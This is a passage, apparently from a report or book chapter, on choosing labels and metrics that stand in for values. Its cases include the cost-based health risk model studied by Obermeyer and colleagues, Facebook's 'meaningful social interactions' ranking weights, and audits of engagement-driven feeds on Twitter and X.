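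Working from the ideal target down to the data may also be unrealistic. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they chose what to predict. Most had to make do with existing data. They tried one target, looked at the results and adjusted it. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The data scientists weighed validity against simplicity, cost, predictive accuracy and how easily the model would transfer to other places. They were flexible about validity, but several had strict cut-offs for accuracy. One wouldn't continue with a project that scored below 0.7 on a common scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suspect that accuracy is treated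 more strictly because it fits into a single number.

By making do, the data scientists also learned things that planning might have missed. One team building an essay-marking tool adopted the field's most prominent accuracy metric and found that its model almost never gave the top mark, while some students rewrote their essays dozens of times to get it. Another team had reliable reading scores from only a few schools, so it used performance on an early lesson as a stand-in everywhere and checked this against the scores it had. A third team's model predicted the results of coeliac disease tests well, but a data scientist realised that the patients with test results were those who already looked ill to their doctors. The clinic wanted to screen everybody, and the team could find no way around the problem, so it abandoned the project.

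These cases support writing the target first, as long as the team expects to learn from the data. The team can revise the actual target many times, but it should change the ideal target only if someone openly decides that the original purpose was wrong. The coeliac team knew when to stop because it could compare its data with what the model was meant to do.

### Values that are vague, conflicting or not practised

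Some statements are too vague to turn into labels. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had this problem even with diabetes in dogs, which vets could recognise but couldn't write down rules for. The data scientist and a vet read the clinical notes of animals that the current rules had misclassified, added or changed a rule, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. They accepted that about a tenth of the labels would still be wrong. A newspaper could do the same with "well informed" by asking its editors to judge real stories and discuss the ones they disagree on.

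The target for a chat assistant can be vaguer, because developers can train the assistant on principles written in ordinary language. *C3AI* (2025) cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce a relatively harmless assistant, but more specific principles gave finer control over behaviour. "Honest help" might therefore be a workable start for the chat assistant, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should volunteer bad news.

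Values can also conflict. The newspaper may want informed readers and enough subscribers to pay its reporters, and some stories serve one aim at the expense of the other. A phrase like "quality engagement" hides this conflict and leaves whichever engineer sets the weights to resolve it. It is better to give each value its own row in the table and record who has authority to decide between them.

Organisations find it hardest to admit that their practice differs from a stated value. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition, among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Passi and Barocas quote an account in which this brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. If such a university has promised opportunity for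 all, no choice of label will make the system serve that promise. An honest entry in the ideal-target column would be "the smallest discount that will bring this applicant here", and the university would then have to change either the system or the promise.

### Whose values count

CarCorp's definition of a good lead reflected what dealers wanted and what would keep them as customers. It did not include whether the loan would be good for the borrower, so a team could have measured that target perfectly and still left out the borrower's interests.

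*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that even a transparent system with a well-specified objective can serve one group of principals at the expense of others. The argument borrows from economics, where a principal is somebody on whose behalf an agent acts. LaCroix treats this conflict between principals as a separate source of failure from a wrong objective or people's inability to see what a system is doing. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities that the system affects most have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that engineers can't solve the problem alone, and that institutions must keep negotiating whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

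The organisation's own values arguably deserve priority, since it made the promise and will answer for the results. But *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) warns that AI systems that follow only their operators' intentions will also carry out harmful ones, such as making addictive products. Users' values aren't enough either. The newspaper's editors may want readers to be informed, the readers may want to relax after work, and their neighbours have an interest in how well both groups understand the next election.

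An organisation can at least let these groups argue about the ideal target before anyone builds a model. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a health plan whose ethics programme put patients on a committee with care providers, employers and policymakers. The committee wrote a framework for people buying or using algorithms and revised it until it was practical.

### Asking the public

Developers of chat assistants have tried to gather values from far more people than could sit on a committee. The best-known attempt builds on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the individual choices of paid raters.

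For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), members of the public proposed guidelines for an AI model's behaviour and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand into a constitution, and then trained and evaluated a model. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, this model performed as well as or better than one trained on a constitution written by the AI company Anthropic.

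That result suggests that public input need not make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the model does what the public asked. *C3AI* points out that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle in its constitution. The process is also a form of majority rule, so a principle that matters greatly to a small group can lose the vote. The researchers also have some influence when they rewrite the guidelines, since two people could turn the same guideline into different principles.

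*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* proposes moral graph elicitation, a method that collects judgements about which values are wiser in a particular situation. Each entry in the graph contains a context and two cards describing values, and records which card people consider wiser there. If a user asks whether to leave a job, one card might describe giving a clear recommendation, and a wiser one might describe helping the person work out what they would miss. This gives a developer more guidance than a count of votes for "be helpful", because it ties the value to a situation and compares it with an alternative. The results still depend on who makes the comparisons and which contexts they consider.

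With either method, the developer ends up with a better-founded statement of values, which it must still turn into training examples or scores.

### When the metric replaces the value

Even a well-written target can lose its influence once people use a metric every day. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how a person or group with rich or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of those values, often a number, which then comes to dominate their decisions. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report explaining that the ranking grossly oversimplified quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and focused on raising their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

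An organisation can be in this position without changing its mission statement. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as they always did but use the metric to judge whether they are living up to them. A newspaper's editors may sincerely say that they care about informing the public and then use page views to decide which stories succeeded. If they regularly asked whether page views still served that purpose, and were prepared to drop them, Nguyen would call this controlled use of a proxy rather than capture.

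The argument applies even to well-chosen metrics. Large institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, which makes those numbers insensitive to local circumstances. Nguyen illustrates this with old English land measures. A hide was the amount of land that could support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant administrator, but a family can't tell from the acreage alone whether they can live on the land. Nguyen grants that standard measures are efficient and motivating, and doesn't claim that adopting one is always wrong. The drawback is that people stop adjusting their values to fit their own situation.

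Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but disputes this explanation. Every proxy distorts the value it stands for, by definition, and proxies are useful when the value is too complicated to measure. For Neth, the important question is when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes gives one answer, but Neth finds its compactness condition unsatisfactory because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

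Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if something the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every feasible situation with it at its minimum is worse than today. Fully maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than when they started. In the earlier example with *a* and *b*, where the proxy counts only *a*, the condition holds for a team that starts with 5 units of each, and maximising the proxy lowers value by 1.31. For a team that starts with 2 units of each, the condition fails and maximising the proxy raises value by 0.33.

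Both teams still end up 1.31 below the best possible value. Neth calls this shortfall the ideal proxy loss and compares it with the cost of finding and pursuing the true value. If that cost is less than 1.31, in the same units, finding and pursuing the true value is better than maximising the proxy. These results apply to the long run, when a system has maximised the proxy. A proxy may be harmless if nobody optimises it too hard.

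The two accounts differ on a newspaper whose editors think only in page views but never push hard to raise them. In Neth's model, nothing is lost until optimisation begins, whereas for Nguyen the editors have already given up shaping their values to fit their paper and its readers. Nguyen's concern also bears on Neth's remedy. Neth suggests optimising a proxy only until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one, and admits that the decline may be slow or hard to see. The people watching for it must also still judge by the original value, because editors who measure success in page views would see the number rising and carry on.

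## Cost as a stand-in for need: choosing the label in a prediction model

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients in these programmes get a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive and scarce, so health systems rely on commercial prediction models to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest need, but the standard label in these models has been each patient's future cost of care.

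*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used models. Outsiders can rarely study these models because they are proprietary, but the researchers had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health records. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white.

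Each year the model gave every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the hospital gave the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

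### Why the usual checks passed

A score is calibrated across groups if people in different groups with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. The model's scores were calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An analyst who checked only cost would have reported that the model treated both groups alike.

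Obermeyer and colleagues then ran the same test on health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

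The model could predict cost accurately and still misjudge health because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Matching patients on the specific conditions reduced the gap to $1,144. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest other possible causes, including problems with transport and childcare, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them. Less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

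Suppose each extra chronic condition added $1,800 a year to any patient's costs. A Black patient would then need one more condition than a white patient to have the same expected cost, and therefore the same score. A more accurate cost model wouldn't close this gap, because it would also reproduce the difference in spending more accurately.

To measure the gap's effect, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better label would probably raise it less, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a real model must predict in advance.

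### What happened when the label changed

The researchers next trained three models on the hospital's data. The models had the same inputs, which again excluded race, and the same training method, and differed only in the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores, among patients not used in training.

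| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but the group's share of all spending fell by about a quarter. That drop matters only if the programme's purpose is to find expensive patients. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system concerned only with money would therefore have a reason to predict avoidable cost instead,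 and that change alone raised the Black share to 21%.

The three sets of predictions were highly correlated, and a team could have defended any of them as a sensible measure of who would benefit. The industry also expected models to predict cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### How the manufacturer and regulators responded

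The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They regarded this as a first step and began an unpaid collaboration on better measures of health, which they hoped to include in a future version of the model.

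On 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to the head of UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the model. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies the product as Impact Pro and quotes the regulators' demand that the company show it was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the regulators were asking about patients' needs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company also argued that hospitals should consider many things besides the score, most importantly the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

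The hospital's records offer little support for that second defence, because having a doctor review the scores made up for very little of what the label had got wrong. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random, keeping the same enrolment rate at each level of risk, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised it to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so these figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone.

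### Other models that use care as a measure of need

Emergency departments had a similar problem without machine learning. Nearly all US emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a set of rules that combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. In their playbook for organisations, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that equally urgent patients can use different amounts of care depending on their race and insurance. The forecast therefore lets differences in access to care affect a decision that should depend on who can't safely wait.

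Some newer care management models don't use cost at all. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes one at UC Davis Health in California that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. The team chose 31 inputs from 215 candidates after looking for patterns of missing data in each group. The health system had already decided it needed to reduce those visits, so the team did not choose the label.

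When the team tested the model on 114,311 patients, its calibration differed by race. It predicted significantly lower probabilities of hospitalisation for African American, Hispanic, and Asian American and Pacific Islander patients than for white patients. It also predicted lower probabilities for people living in less healthy neighbourhoods. Impact Pro had predicted its own label, cost, about equally well for Black and white patients, so developers who replace cost with another label still need to check calibration across groups.

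Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of need. In the 2019 sample, Black patients had nearly twice as many emergency visits as white patients but fewer outpatient appointments. Some emergency visits presumably happen because patients couldn't get ordinary care earlier. A label that counts these visits will include some people whom a cost label misses, but it may miss people who avoid hospitals altogether.

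By 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI, and about three quarters of those hospitals tested at least some of their models for bias. A model like Impact Pro would pass any bias test that compared its predictions only with its own label.

### How to audit a label

Obermeyer and colleagues turned their method into a procedure that other organisations can follow. It starts from the written ideal target, and its central step is to draw one graph.

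1. Choose the groups to compare, such as patients of different races, or rural and urban patients.
2. Check that the model predicts its actual target equally well for each group.
3. Rank people by the model's score and put the score on the x-axis, in percentiles or tenths.
4. Put the ideal target on the y-axis. For each group, draw a line through its average at each score, with 95% confidence intervals.
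5. Compare the lines. If one group's line is higher, its members must be in greater need to get the same score. Where the lines are hard to tell apart, run a statistical test at the cut-off that the organisation uses for decisions.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with other measures of the ideal target.
7. Retrain the model on a label closer to the ideal target, changing nothing else, and draw the graphs again with the new scores.

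If no suitable label exists, the organisation can collect new data. If it can't, the playbook recommends that it suspend the model or stop using it.

Step 6 is necessary because no available measure of need is perfect. Patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed, and a hospital can measure blood pressure only in people who turn up. If Black patients miss diagnoses for the same reasons they miss treatment, a count of chronic conditions will understate how ill they are, and the true gap will be larger than the graph shows. The researchers therefore used five laboratory and clinical measures alongside the count.

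*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) works out what such a graph can establish. If a measure is a consequence of true need, and group membership affects it only through need, then lines that differ on the measure must also differ on true need. Matching lines don't establish equal need without further assumptions, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference.

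Mhasawade and colleagues warn that if the label is biased, trying to fix an unfair model by fitting it more closely to each group can itself introduce unfairness. A separate cost model for Black patients, for example, would learn more exactly how little the health system spends on them. According to the playbook, leaving race out of the cost model did not prevent the bias, but including it in a model with the right label might improve the predictions. Teams should therefore choose the label before deciding on the inputs.

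A team can also compare labels before it builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes AEquity, a measure based on how learnable each group's data are. Among high-risk patients, the difference in AEquity between Black and white patients was 0.47 when the label was total cost, and not significantly different from zero when the label was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences persisted even with active chronic conditions as the label.

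### Why an accurate label can still mislead

Replacing cost with a real health outcome may not be enough. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A hospital that followed the model would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

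The label there was death, which hospitals record accurately and everyone agrees is important. But the hospital needed to know who would die without intensive treatment, and the records showed who had died after whatever treatment the doctors chose. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call this an intervention effect. They identify it as one of five sources of target variable bias, or systematic differences between the outcome experts care about and the label in the data.

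| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the outcome it stands for | Cost stands for medical need |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Intensive care saved patients with asthma |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Courts see who is arrested again on bail only among people they release |
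| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the data represent groups unevenly | A group that judges seldom released has few recorded outcomes |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor acted on a test result that the model never receives |

Measurement error can affect any prediction, but the other four arise when the decision the model informs also changes the outcome. This is the case in most real uses, because organisations usually make predictions to act on them. Laboratory experiments often avoid the problem by asking people and models to estimate something fixed, such as the nutritional content of a meal.

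For decisions of this kind, Guerdan and colleagues recommend including the decision in the definition of the target. The hypothetical health service did this when it looked for patients who would miss an appointment without a lift. Similarly, a bank choosing borrowers should predict who would default if given the loan. Past records show each person's outcome under only one decision, so the team has to estimate the outcome under the other. The estimate can be reliable only if the records contain whatever influenced the original decisions.

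Care management has the same difficulty. A patient who got extra help last year may look healthier this year because of it, and a model trained on that outcome would learn that such patients need little help. The 2019 researchers ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind on their health measures. The programmes' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most is a harder problem, because some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments.

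The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, can expose many of these problems before anyone trains a model. A team imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what would still worry them. Selecting patients by perfectly predicted cost would still pass over Black patients who are sicker than the white patients selected. Perfectly predicting death under current treatment would still make asthma look protective. Where the data contain several plausible labels, a team can also train on one and test on the others, as in the three-label experiment.

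### Why more data can make a model worse

Developers commonly give a model every input they have, on the theory that it will ignore whatever doesn't help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can fail when the label is a proxy. Its main example is a model that predicts arrests to estimate who will commit crimes.

The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that people in two neighbourhoods commit an average of four offences a year, with the same variation between individuals. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first neighbourhood and for a tenth in the second. Two people, one from each, were both arrested twice last year. The person in the second neighbourhood has probably committed more offences, because more of them go unpunished there. Under a standard statistical model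 of such counts, with offending rates that follow a gamma distribution with a variance of 8, the expected figures for next year are:

| | Expected arrests | Expected offences |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the heavily policed neighbourhood | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Person in the lightly policed neighbourhood | 0.7 | 6.7 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the neighbourhood improves its predictions of arrests, but the model then ranks the first person as the greater risk, even though the second is more likely to commit a crime.

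Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition. Let *Y* be the true outcome and *X* the inputs already in the model, which a team has trained on a proxy for *Y*. Adding another input, *Z*, changes the model's mean squared error on the true outcome as follows:

error with *Z* − error without *Z* ≥ −2 × average covariance of *Y* and the prediction with *Z*, among people with the same *X*

If that covariance is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so adding *Z* makes the predictions of *Y* worse. For a single input with a linear effect on the prediction, this means a team should leave the input out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the conventional advice holds and more inputs generally help.

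The rule is hard to apply because it depends on the true outcome, which the team usually can't see. The team can collect the true outcome for a small sample, too small to train on but large enough to compare sets of inputs, or simulate it under a range of assumptions. The researchers ran such a simulation with records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others with the same age and arrest record. Including the neighbourhood was better if those people were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to offend again. The team can't tell from the data alone which assumption is true, so it needs someone who knows how the police work.

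They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care management data. Both models predicted cost, one from 150 inputs and the other from 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A team whose only label is cost can therefore still reduce the damage by using mainly inputs that describe health.

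This is harder when the input is text, because a letter or an application contains many clues that nobody chose to include. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses models that score applicants. It imagines changing the name and pronouns in an application and measuring how far the score moves. Suppose that past assessors added *b* points to men's scores and took *b* points from women's. A model that predicts those scores perfectly from the text will then have this much extra bias:

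2*b* × (probability that the applicant is a man, judging from the male version − the same probability for the female version)

If *b* is 5 points and the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, the label adds 8 points of bias. If the model receives the application in a form that gives no clue to gender, the label adds none. Some bias can remain even then, because a model trained on an unbiased label may still score the two versions differently.

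## Engagement as a stand-in for what people value: choosing the signals in a ranked feed

A cost model predicts one label, but a ranked feed usually predicts several actions that a user might take on each post, and somebody decides how much each action counts. Most large platforms rely mainly on engagement, meaning a user's recorded actions on an item, such as clicks, shares, comments and viewing time. These actions are some evidence of what people want, but a count of comments includes both furious and grateful replies.

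### How one weight reorders a feed

Suppose a feed has three posts to put in order for one user. A model has predicted how likely the user is to like each post, respond with an emoji or comment, and the formula is:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(emoji) + 30 × P(comment)

| Post | P(like) | P(emoji) | P(comment) | Score | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 40% | 10% | 2% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
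| A local paper's guide to new bus routes | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| A stranger's insult about a political party | 5% | 12% | 6% | 2.45 | 0.95 |

The insult ranks first, even though the user is less likely to like it than any other post, because its 6% chance of a comment contributes 1.80 of its 2.45 points. Cutting the weight on comments from 30 to 5 puts the photo first.

The photo ranks above the bus guide whatever positive weights the platform picks, because the photo has a higher probability for all three actions. If the user would be happier to have seen the guide, the formula needs a different kind of signal.

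Finding good weights is hard even for a platform that only wants people to come back. Cunningham and colleagues found that the seven platforms at their workshop had no agreed method. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Records of past behaviour are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ in other ways from people who don't, and a company can't use the records to fully separate those differences from the effect of commenting.

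### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook used points of this kind when it rebuilt its News Feed in 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as a feed more about connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

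The company called its new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructs MSI as a weighted sum of predicted interactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.

Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. It had some evidence for these choices. According to KEYT, the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

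*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that each emoji reaction, including the angry face, had counted for five likes since 2017. The reasoning was that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled that the post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021).

The change worked by the company's business measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the site declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. There is much less evidence that the change served the stated value. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the recent MSI changes and a group who had gone without them for six months. Another test found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level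 of satisfaction. But Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that their feeds had got worse.

Publishers noticed a different effect. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. A list mocking things that white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but political parties made the same complaint. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

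Facebook's own researchers likewise found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Machine Learning Times, which reprinted part of Merril and Oremus's article, reports that data scientists confirmed a similar pattern in 2019 for posts that attracted angry emojis.

The well-being survey was poorly suited to detecting this because it compared users who had the new ranking with users who didn't, and publishers and parties write for both groups. If they had made their posts angrier, both groups' feeds would have drawn on those angrier posts.

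Facebook was slow to repair its feed. In spring 2020, it stopped using the likelihood of long reshare chains to boost health and civic posts. Staff proposed extending this change to other subjects, and a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, records Zuckerberg's answer: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to measure something good for users, but a repair could now be rejected for materially lowering it.

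Also in 2020, the company cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this simply favoured posts that provoke comments, though no public document confirms or rules this out. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, reports that emoji reactions were worth between zero and two points by that September. Facebook eventually cut the weight on the angry face to zero, and according to the blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, engagement did not change. In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

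### Why people keep scrolling when they would rather stop

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform could make a similar mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness and not about profit. They compare it to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

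In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's judgement counts as what the user really wants. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective side, and costs *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. There is also a probability *p* that an item catches the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness. The averages are:

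items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants and the second covers the part after they would like to leave. If the net value is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. With *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, the rounded results for four feeds are:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value |
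|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Posts stay interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Posts are harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Posts are harder still to put down | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

Lengthening the session from 10 items to 14 can therefore make the user better off or much worse off, and the platform can't tell which from session length. If the platform keeps making posts harder to put down, sessions get longer until the visit is worth nothing to the user, who then quits. The platform sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

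Posts that make people want to keep scrolling can also be better posts. Suppose *v* rises by 0.4 × *p*, so that posts with more appeal to the impulsive side also please the reflective side a little more. Net value then climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* rises to 0.5, and falls to zero when *p* is about 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only until *p* reaches 0.5.

The model depends on treating the reflective side as the real person, and someone who enjoys watching silly videos all evening might disagree. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, partly because people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. On either view, the model implies that return visits contain information that session length lacks, because the reflective side decides whether to open the app. That information is limited to whether a visit is worth more than nothing.

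### Audits of Twitter and X

If people's behaviour matched their considered wishes, an engagement-based feed would also be the feed they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

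The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the chronological ratings.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger they felt themselves | +0.27 |
| Happiness they felt themselves | +0.12 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
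| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Their own view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Their own view of their side after reading | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was a weak but positive guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, though, it favoured those they wanted less. The comparison with followed accounts rules out the explanation that people just choose to follow angry accounts. In a separate study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets relative to what users had subscribed to.

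One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering about 20 tweets per person according to what that person said they wanted to see, then keeping the top ten. The resulting feed had a happier, less angry and less partisan tone than Twitter's. But it was more pleasant partly because people heard less from their opponents. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

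There may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote, because there were only 20 tweets to choose from and half of them had been picked for engagement. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided the tilt towards the reader's own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas ordinary users scroll past many.

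More recent research traces the problem to particular signals. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Participants rated how important 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, were to them, and a language model identified which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed. The values in posts from accounts people followed matched their own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted from among these posts was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second sample, it was slightly positive for Republicans and again negative for Democrats.

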